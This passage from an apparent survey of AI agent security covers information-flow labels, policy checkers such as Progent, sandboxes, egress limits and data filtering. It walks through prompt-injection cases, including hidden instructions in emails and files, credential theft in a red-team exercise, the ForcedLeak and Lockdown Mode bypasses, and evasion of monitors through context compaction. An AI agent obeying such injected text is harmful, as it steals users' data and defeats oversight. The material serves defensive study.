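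*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles that also apply to agents. Least privilege gives a program only the permissions its job requires. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule grants it. Complete mediation checks every access, as Anderson had required. A mail assistant built this way could send mail only when the task calls for it, and the monitor would block any call that no rule allows. Smith observes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) that least privilege became standard practice, while complete mediation did not catch on.

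### Labels for trust and secrecy

A list of permissions can allow an assistant to send email, but it can't show whether a particular email contains bank details or whether a stranger's text prompted it. Information-flow control provides this information through data labels like those in CaMeL.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The integrity level i is either trusted or untrusted, and R is the set of people who may read the data. When software mixes two pieces of data, the result has the label

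(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ∨ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i₁ ∨ i₂ is trusted only if both i₁ and i₂ are. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both.

K. J. Biba published rules for integrity levels in 1977, and Narisetty and colleagues apply them to agents. In one version of the rules, a process that reads data below its level drops to that level, and no process may write to anything above its level. An agent that reads a stranger's email therefore drops to an untrusted level and may not authorise a high-integrity action such as a payment.

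Costa and colleagues turn the two parts of the label into two checks before each tool call:

- Integrity: a consequential call runs only if the choice of tool and every argument are trusted.
- Confidentiality: a call that sends data to a set of recipients C runs only if C ⊆ R, meaning that all of them may read the data.

The confidentiality check doesn't stop an injection from choosing the action. It only ensures that the data goes to people already entitled to it.

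### The mail assistant with labels

In the example of the supplier's message with the hidden request for bank details, the assistant's data might have these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Supplier's address, from the address book | Trusted | User and supplier |
| Free time on Thursday | Trusted | Anyone |
| Supplier's message | Untrusted | User and supplier |
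| Message with bank details | Untrusted | User and bank |

If the assistant keeps everything in one context, each new item can change the label of the whole context, and every later call inherits that label.

| Attempted action | Data in the context | Label of the context | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the supplier the free time | Request, address, free time | Trusted; user and supplier | Allowed |
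| Answer the supplier's question | The above and the supplier's message | Untrusted; user and supplier | Blocked by the integrity check |
| Search the mailbox for bank details | Same | Untrusted; user and supplier | Allowed, if the policy treats searching as harmless |
| Forward the bank details to an outsider | The above and the bank details | Untrusted; user only | Blocked by both checks |
| Answer the supplier after the search | Same | Untrusted; user only | Blocked by both checks |

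The theft fails even if the model fully obeys the attacker. But the integrity check also blocks the reply the user asked for, and after the search, so does the confidentiality check. Combining data can only make a label more restrictive, so if an assistant works long enough in one context, the checks eventually block every action except reading.

Labels also miss implicit flows, in which information escapes without being copied. For example, the supplier could infer that an invoice is unpaid from a visit to its tracking page. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that no secret data flows directly to the wrong place, so someone who can observe the agent's tool calls might still infer something from their order. Preventing this would require banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

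### FIDES: keeping the context trusted

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed a planner, FIDES, to slow the spread of labels. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. It adds a field directly to the context if that wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive. It stores the other fields in memory and shows the model only their names, as in the Dual LLM pattern. For example, the model might see a trusted timestamp but only names for an email's subject and body.

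The assistant can then have an isolated model draft a reply from the stored message, store the draft, and send it to the supplier. The body of the reply is untrusted, but the decision to send it and the recipient's address are both trusted. A policy can allow that combination, which would let through the reply that the table lists as blocked.

When a decision depends on the content of a message, FIDES lets the planner see an answer from a fixed list, such as yes or no, as the Dual LLM pattern does. FIDES also labels the answer with how much information it can carry. A yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three, while free text has no such limit. A policy might therefore let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text guide an action. For example, if the user asks for any meeting request to be added to the calendar, the planner learns only whether there is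 one, and the isolated model fills in the details. An attacker could still create a false calendar entry by sending a fake request.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without the restricted answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks needed. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES with its checks turned off allowed 21, so hiding data was not enough by itself. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent. The cost is clear from the share of tasks completed without an attack:

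| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES averages about 50%, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Some of the loss comes from GPT-4o mishandling the stored names, and switching to OpenAI's o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Other failures are intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity check forbids.

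The perfect security score depends on labels that a real developer would struggle to match. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but little evidence of how often developers would get them right. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a forgotten label as trusted, whereas a fail-safe default would treat it as untrusted.

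### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules instead of labeling data. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For the mail assistant, a rule might allow sending mail only when the recipient is the supplier.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because an injection might influence those proposals, Progent passes each one to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver checks whether

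A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls the current policy allows and A(P′) the set the proposed one would allow. If the condition holds, the new policy is no looser and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

When the supplier asks about delivery dates, the model may propose a rule that lets the agent look up the order. Someone has to approve the rule because it widens the policy, but the assistant can then answer a question that no fixed plan covered. A rule allowing mail to the attacker's address would also need approval. Even if the injection fools the model that writes the policy, the agent can never gain permissions without someone being asked.

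With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed stayed roughly the same. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request to widen the policy, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% attack success rate depended largely on the policy-writing model not adding the attacker's call to the policy. Rejecting every request lowered attack success further, and human review of every policy brought it to zero. The solver's guarantee therefore depends on the approver rejecting some requests.

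### Who writes the rules

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed job, unlike a phone app, whose developer can choose its permissions once. If a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the right policy lets it open that issue and write in the comment box, and nothing else. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then its context contains text from strangers. Clearing the context before writing a new policy would be safe but would discard whatever the agent had learned.

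Even a well-intended policy can have gaps. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four monitors on 33 variants of harmful tool calls, such as calls with slightly altered addresses or file paths. A plain list of permitted tools let through 27 variants, simple checks on the arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and permissions tied to the particular task 1.

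They also tested the strictest monitor with two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor allowed it in 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks were static, but the gap shows how much a monitor can protect a model that has almost no resistance of its own. The attacks that got past the strictest monitor mostly put false content in permitted actions, such as a misleading report in a file the agent was supposed to write.

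### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent adaptive test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write its policies. Their adaptive injection described the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the policy-writing model would permit it.

| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
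|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This result is encouraging, because adaptive attacks had succeeded more than 90% of the time against most filters and trained models, but the test was weak. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack and only eight user tasks from each group. The office tasks don't test Progent, because the model ignored those injections even with no defence. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey it. The researchers didn't try automated optimisation, nor did they try the obvious way around a monitor, which is an attack that uses only permitted calls.

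Progent also had larger drawbacks here than in its designers' tests. With it, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Narisetty and colleagues suggest recording where each argument came from, so that a monitor could apply Biba's rule directly. But a monitor outside the model can't see how the model's hidden reasoning turned untrusted text into an argument. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial attempt at recording origins. Just before a call runs, PACE checks the recorded origins of the call's arguments and whether the user's request authorises its effects. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and a small adaptive search for attacks failed on all 30 of its targets. But PACE's formal guarantee requires that calls blocked by the origin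 check stay blocked. The tested version can restore some of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### When software shortens the conversation

Progent treats the user's request as trusted, so it has to identify which text came from the user. This is difficult in long sessions because the software around an agent condenses older parts of the conversation when the context fills up, a process called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted a model-written summary as if it were a message from the user.

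In one example, a banking agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user had asked only about spending in March. When the agent's context is then compacted, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent uses the summary to derive a new policy that allows the payment. In 100 test pairs, injections succeeded 31 times under Progent after compaction and 33 times with no defence.

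Progent's own integrations write one policy per session. Fei and colleagues modified it to write a new policy for each request because agents with a single policy completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when each request had its own policy.

Better summaries solve only part of the problem. Leading models often flagged planted instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had named an account for the rent, but a notice gave a different one. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the notice's account, while policies based on the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

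Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees text without knowing who wrote it:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the probability that the policy accepts a value from a genuine record, and p_A is the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the text of genuine and forged records differs, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never look alike. If forged invoices look exactly like genuine ones, TV is 0, and a system that accepts 90% of genuine invoices will also accept 90% of forged ones.

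In their remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's messages, each with a cryptographic tag that the software adds on arrival. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. With this protection, no attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes. However, text that the user pastes in still counts as the user's own. And if the user says "pay whatever the invoice says", only checking the invoice's source can reveal a forgery.

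### Rules of thumb for builders

Developers who don't want to build a label system can still check a design for dangerous combinations, such as Willison's lethal trifecta. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is similar but covers more kinds of harm. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

- exposure to untrusted input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
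- the ability to change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval. The last item includes changing things, so the rule covers deleted files and fraudulent payments as well as stolen data.

The mail assistant breaks both rules. The easiest fix is probably to have it write drafts for the user to send. But satisfying the Rule of Two doesn't make an agent safe. An agent with no access to private data could read public web pages and post from a company's account, and a hostile page might then get it to publish the attacker's message.

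The rule that David C recommends, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, is closer to Biba's. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, turn this idea into a formal check. Conflux records the set D of people whose text influenced an action a, and permits the action only if

P(u, a) holds for every u in D

where P(u, a) means that person u has permission to perform a. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access records, so nobody has to write a new policy for each task. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using Ben's report, the update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben may make it. If the author of any text is unknown, Conflux blocks the action.

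Adding someone to D can remove permissions but never add them, so the order of work matters. Suppose only Ava may perform one action and only Ben may perform another, and each action uses that person's own document. An agent that reads both documents before acting can't perform either action. To perform both, it can read Ava's document and perform her action in one branch, then read Ben's document and perform his action in a separate branch.

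Reordering doesn't help with the reply to the supplier, because the assistant has to read the supplier's message before answering it, and the supplier has no permission to send mail from the user's account. The user would have to delegate a narrow right, such as letting the supplier's message prompt a reply to the supplier alone. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define such grants, but their implementation doesn't support them yet.

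Their security proof also assumes an accurate record of authorship. If a colleague copies an attacker's text into a new document and the record names only the colleague, D will omit the attacker. Even when a type of action is permitted, a particular recipient or amount may be unsafe. The design's main purpose also hasn't been tested in practice, because the available AgentDojo runs involved only reading data and included no attempts at a harmful action.

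### Human approval

Most of these systems ask the user when their rules don't settle whether to allow an action. This can work if the requests are rare and specific. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. But a reviewer in an experiment is probably more alert than someone who has already approved a dozen requests that day. Costa and colleagues share the CaMeL paper's concern about approval fatigue, and add that approval requests give attackers a chance to deceive the user.

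Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the effect. In their model, a reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where L is the average number of harmless approval requests per task and k counts earlier attack attempts and earlier requests in the same task. With 0.57 harmless requests per task, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful requests at first, but only 36% after ten earlier attempts or requests. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements of real people, so the simulation shows what fatigue would do at this rate but not how quickly users actually tire.

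Even a reviewer who never tires will probably approve a harmful request if enough are submitted. A reviewer who consistently catches 90% of harmful requests will still approve at least one of 25 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. In the simulation, a fully compromised model with no monitor got a severe action approved in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer never tired, and in every episode when fatigue was included.

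The strictest monitor already blocked all of the most severe actions, so asking a person to approve them added nothing. Human review helped more when it covered minor actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text. Against a fully compromised model, this review reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale, but it required about one approval request for every two harmless tasks.

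Aljumaily and colleagues also propose an approval budget, which automatically denies an agent's requests for approval after it has made a set number in one task. With a limit of three, the reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests would have at most a 27% chance of approving at least one (1 − 0.9³), however many the attacker tried to send. The limit would also block a legitimate fourth request.

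## Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A monitor that checks tool calls can decide whether an agent may run a program, but it can tell little from the call about what the program will do. Once running, the program can read any file and contact any server that the machine allows. For this reason, an O'Reilly article on agent security recommends containing code separately, even where rules govern every tool call. The controls for this are set on the machines, networks and accounts the agent uses, and are designed for the case where an attacker already controls the model.

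Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise at the company in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own defences rely on checking whether an action matches what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have stopped the theft.

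The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes the same point more generally in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026). An injection that does little damage through an agent with narrow permissions could steal data or alter systems through one with stored credentials and wide access to files.

### Isolated execution

A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network connections a program can use. Suppose the mail assistant runs code to read spreadsheets attached to messages. Without a sandbox, an injection in a spreadsheet could make that code search the user's documents or install a program that keeps running. If the code runs in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the spreadsheet, it can't steal or damage anything else.

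Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of three products. A container separates a program from others on the same server, while a virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system.

| Product | Boundary | What a hijacked agent can still reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, when it runs code | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The files in that session | No lasting workspace, and no access to the user's own files |
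| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | Files it may read, and a workspace it may change | The user has to judge requests for exceptions |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | Virtual machine on the user's machine | The folder the user shares, and any connected services | Slower to start, and hidden from the company's security software |

Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked the user to approve every command, file change and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Adding a sandbox, which lets the agent work freely within fixed limits, cut the number of requests by 84%. The limits also apply to any program that the agent's commands start, according to Anthropic's documentation.

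A sandbox can't protect what is inside it. A hijacked Cowork agent could ruin the files in the shared folder, so Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only or forbid deletion. A sandbox also has no effect on tools that act outside it. The mail assistant's sending tool works through the mail server, so isolating the assistant's code would not stop the assistant from forwarding bank details.

Mistakes at the boundary can undo the isolation. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project before asking the user whether to trust it, which allowed a hostile project to run code without the user's agreement. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer. Anthropic reports that established isolation software held up across its products, and that the failures were in components it had built itself.

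### Limits on outgoing connections

To steal data, an attacker has to get it out of the sandbox. An egress control sends all outgoing connections through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that blocks any destination not on an approved list. The proxy blocks these connections whatever the agent's reason for making them, so it would have stopped the theft in the February exercise. It cannot stop a hijacked agent from deleting files or giving the user false information, because neither requires a connection to the attacker.

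An allowlist of approved sites can still let an agent leak data, because many different people can receive data through the same site. Claude Code's proxy checks the site's name but not what the agent sends there. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation warned that allowing a broad domain such as github.com, where anyone can open an account, could let data leak.

Anthropic's own service caused this problem in Cowork. The allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, since Cowork can't work without it. Outside researchers put a file containing hidden instructions and a key to an account they controlled in the shared folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly": the proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved.

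Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address. It fixed the problem by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the machine's own session token. This restricts which account can receive data, as well as which site. The approach resembles the capability that Hardy proposed for the confused compiler.

An approved domain can also change owners. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. An attacker could put instructions in a public form for sales enquiries, and they would be stored in the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it would follow the instructions, gathering customer data and sending it to a domain that Salesforce trusted. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, quotes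 Noma as saying that the domain's registration had expired, so anyone could buy it. The researchers bought it for about five dollars, according to the O'Reilly article.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The list of trusted addresses still needs upkeep, because another domain on it could expire.

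Even a connection that only fetches pages can leak data. If an attacker can see which of 1,024 approved pages an agent requests, each request can reveal up to 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A 16-digit number holds about 53 bits, so six requests could leak it. Serving pages from a stored copy prevents this leak because the request never reaches the site's owner, but the agent then works from old information.

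### Credentials and identities

An attacker who copies a password can use it later from another computer. The simplest protection is to keep passwords, keys and other credentials out of the sandbox, so that a hijacked agent can't copy them.

The agent still has to use the accounts those credentials open, so some developers route its requests through a proxy that adds the credentials. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for the web version of Claude Code. When the agent uploads code to GitHub, its request first goes to this proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks, for example, that the upload goes only to the branch set for that task, then attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

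A broker for the mail assistant could hold the key to the mailbox and accept only requests for messages from the supplier. The planted search for bank details would then fail, but as with CaMeL, a permitted reply could still contain false content.

Credentials that enter the sandbox can be limited in scope and short-lived. Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced rights for one session, and Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's login. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token remains useful, but a program can copy a mailbox in minutes, so limited scope matters more during the attack.

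The O'Reilly article recommends going further by granting permissions for one action at a time and withdrawing them as soon as the action is over. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but lists it as an open problem. Many people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and having to approve each run would defeat the purpose.

If several agents share one key, nobody can tell which of them used it, and cancelling it stops them all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. A central register would record each agent's role, and services would refuse any agent or key not on it.

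Separate identities make it harder to impersonate an agent and easier to shut one down. They don't reveal that an agent has been hijacked, because it still presents genuine keys. In the guidance's example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent that has access to finances, email and contracts. The attacker then uses the agent's access to approve payments, and the logs record this as normal activity by a trusted agent.

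It is also unclear whose permissions an agent should have. Anthropic is undecided between giving agents their own identities and having them inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mixture. The Frontier Model Forum points out that today's login standards assume either one authenticated person or a machine that behaves predictably.

### Add-on tools and their descriptions

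Developers often connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An outside tool is risky because its code may be malicious and any text it returns enters the model's context. The tool's description also enters the context and influences which tool the model picks. The six agencies warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under familiar-sounding names. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with descriptions that follow a standard format and avoid persuasive language.

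Some developers offer directories of vetted tools and let users test other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Vetting can keep out malicious code and lookalike tools, but it is less reliable for tools that run on someone else's server, because the owner can change them at any time after approval. If a tool runs on the user's own machine, the user can inspect it and stay on the version they checked.

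Vetting a tool also doesn't help when the tool is trustworthy but the text it returns is malicious. A connector that works as intended will fetch a document from GitHub along with any injection in it. Anthropic therefore scans tool results before they reach the model. This defence relies on recognising attacks, so it has the usual weaknesses of that approach.

An agent that can edit its own tool settings can undo these restrictions. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes such a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding environment. Text in a hostile project led the agent to read private information and write it into a settings file. Another feature then acted on the changed settings and sent the information out, though no single step broke a rule. Amazon fixed the flaw in January, and it was disclosed in August. In June, Amazon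 had to fix another flaw that let injected text rewrite sensitive settings files. A safer design would keep those files where the agent can't write to them.

Other software on the same machine can also be a problem. In July the security company Manifold showed that any other browser extension could trigger built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome and have it read the user's mail, documents and calendar (Constantin 2026, *AI agent security*). Claude's extension waited for a click but did not check whether a person had made it.

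### What an agent may remember

Many agents save notes, instructions and files for later sessions. An injection that reaches this long-term memory can affect the agent each time it starts, even after the original message is gone. For example, the supplier's email might get the mail assistant to record a false account number for the supplier. The user could then lose money a month later when they ask the assistant to prepare a payment.

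The strictest control is to save nothing. Claude.ai's container is deleted after each session, along with anything planted in its files. A less strict rule would let only the user's own words change the memory, or require the user to approve each new entry. The assistant would then not save genuine updates from the supplier, such as a new delivery day, unless the user confirmed them.

These limits stop a single injection from becoming permanent, but they don't prevent harm in the session where it arrives or ensure that approved entries are true. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that operators can return an agent to a known good state. Rolling back helps only after someone notices the problem and works out when it began. Anthropic expects to need classifiers that check saved material at the start of each session.

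### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies network limits to ChatGPT, a mass-market product. OpenAI launched it for business and education customers on 13 February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as an optional setting for people with unusually high security needs.

The mode tries to stop stolen data from leaving, but does not block the injections themselves. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off agent mode and the research tool, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. For personal accounts, it also blocks live connections to outside services, and changes made through them, where these conflict with its protections. A mail assistant that depended on a blocked connection could not read new messages or send replies.

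OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says the setting will "substantially reduce the risk" of data theft through prompt injection but is not guaranteed to prevent it. The page lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks and says that an injection in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. The mode changes neither ChatGPT's memory nor network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

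When OpenAI first described Lockdown Mode in February, it said the mode worked by "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). By June, OpenAI wrote more cautiously of "limiting" such requests. Willison (2026) wrote that month that the mode "looks really good to me" because it removes one part of the lethal trifecta.

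The security company Check Point then found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview web pages inside a conversation, and this feature's own restrictions left open a path to the outside that Lockdown Mode did not cover. An attacker could have used it to send out the contents of a chat or show the user a convincing fake message that led to malware. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the theft required no action by the user in the desktop application. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and the details became public in early November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the fix on its own servers.

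A network limit has to cover every route out of the application, including features that seem unrelated to the network. Saltzer and Schroeder called for this kind of complete mediation in 1975. Lockdown Mode restricts a list of features, so its protection depends on the list being complete. A single gateway that blocks everything by default makes complete mediation easier, because a forgotten feature stops working instead of leaking data.

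OpenAI has something close to such a gateway for browsing, because live requests never leave its network. Previews are harder to control because the application displays them on the user's device, which has its own internet connection. Every feature that can display outside content on the device becomes part of the trusted base.

Parts of ChatGPT other than Lockdown Mode also had overlooked paths. In October another company, Parameter Labs, described a separate flaw in the preview feature that could let an attacker take over a user's account. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had already reported in March that the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code had an unnoticed connection to the public internet. More such paths seem likely in a large application that changes often. But these were ordinary software faults that OpenAI could fix for all users,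 and rewording an injection won't reopen a path that OpenAI has closed.

### Recommendations and actual use

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on detection alone. It recommends restricting an agent's tools and actions through controls outside the agent's reasoning, which no text in the context can override. Because strict limits can make an agent much less useful, it also recommends classifiers to reduce the number of attacks that succeed. For an email agent, it suggests letting the agent accept messages only from trusted senders, access only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients.

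The six agencies are more cautious. In guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access. They recommend starting with few permissions and adding more as experience grows. Taken literally, the limit on sensitive tasks would rule out the mail assistant in most offices, since a work mailbox nearly always holds something sensitive.

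Anthropic tells developers to build containment before working on the model's behaviour. It also advises matching the isolation to the user. A programmer can often judge whether a command is safe to approve, but an office worker usually can't and so needs a boundary that is always on.

There seems to be no public survey of how many organisations follow such advice. The O'Reilly article says that most company teams, when asked, say they secure their agents by cleaning inputs, hardening prompts and running classifiers. This is the writer's impression, not a measurement, but the way developers offer the controls suggests that many users go without them. Lockdown Mode is off by default, and OpenAI said at its launch that most users did not need it. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, users had to start it with a command.

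## Limiting what a successful jailbreak can obtain

Sandboxes, permissions and network limits control what an agent does, but they do little when the answer itself is harmful. If an authorised user asks for help making a weapon and reads the reply, a system like CaMeL or Progent has no tool call to block. These controls still matter when the jailbroken model is an agent. A network limit, for example, can stop it from attacking a website.

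A structural defence against jailbreaking has to limit what an answer can contain or how many answers a person can get. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, reserve some abilities for verified users, or restrict what each account can do.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Training-data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins, whereas Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with a finished model that may well have learned about that subject.

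The main public experiment on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to keep biology that could help with weapons out of the training data. A program checked every document against a list of key terms, and a small classifier could then judge whether documents with two or more of them were really about the subject. More than 90% of documents did not need the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more key terms, about 8% of the main training data.

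Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that version and showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

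Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect at Anthropic. Filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the model lost

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of its advantage over guessing, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. The unfiltered model knew so little that this says only a limited amount about stronger ones.

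Broad filtering of training data removes useful science along with the dangerous parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to reduce this loss by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and aimed to preserve the rest of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

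O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which need no special knowledge. Hacking is probably hard to filter out too, because much of the skill is ordinary programming.

### Why missing knowledge can be put back

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak can still bring it out. If the model never learned a fact, no jailbreak can retrieve it, although a capable model might work it out from related facts.

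The user can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. An assistant with web search can find such text by itself. A person could run the same search, but the model may still help them understand and apply the results.

Someone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune it on the missing subject. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Circuit Breakers, one of those later defences, stopped working even after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text. Circuit Breakers helped the filtered models resist dangerous text supplied in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood both attacks together.

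The 10,000 steps are impressive only by comparison with other defences. A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the filter with less than $100 of computing. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

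Maiwald and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and other institutions studied a field where that obstacle hardly exists. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text, and most of the relevant sequences are public. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered models did, but 99% as much on other proteins.

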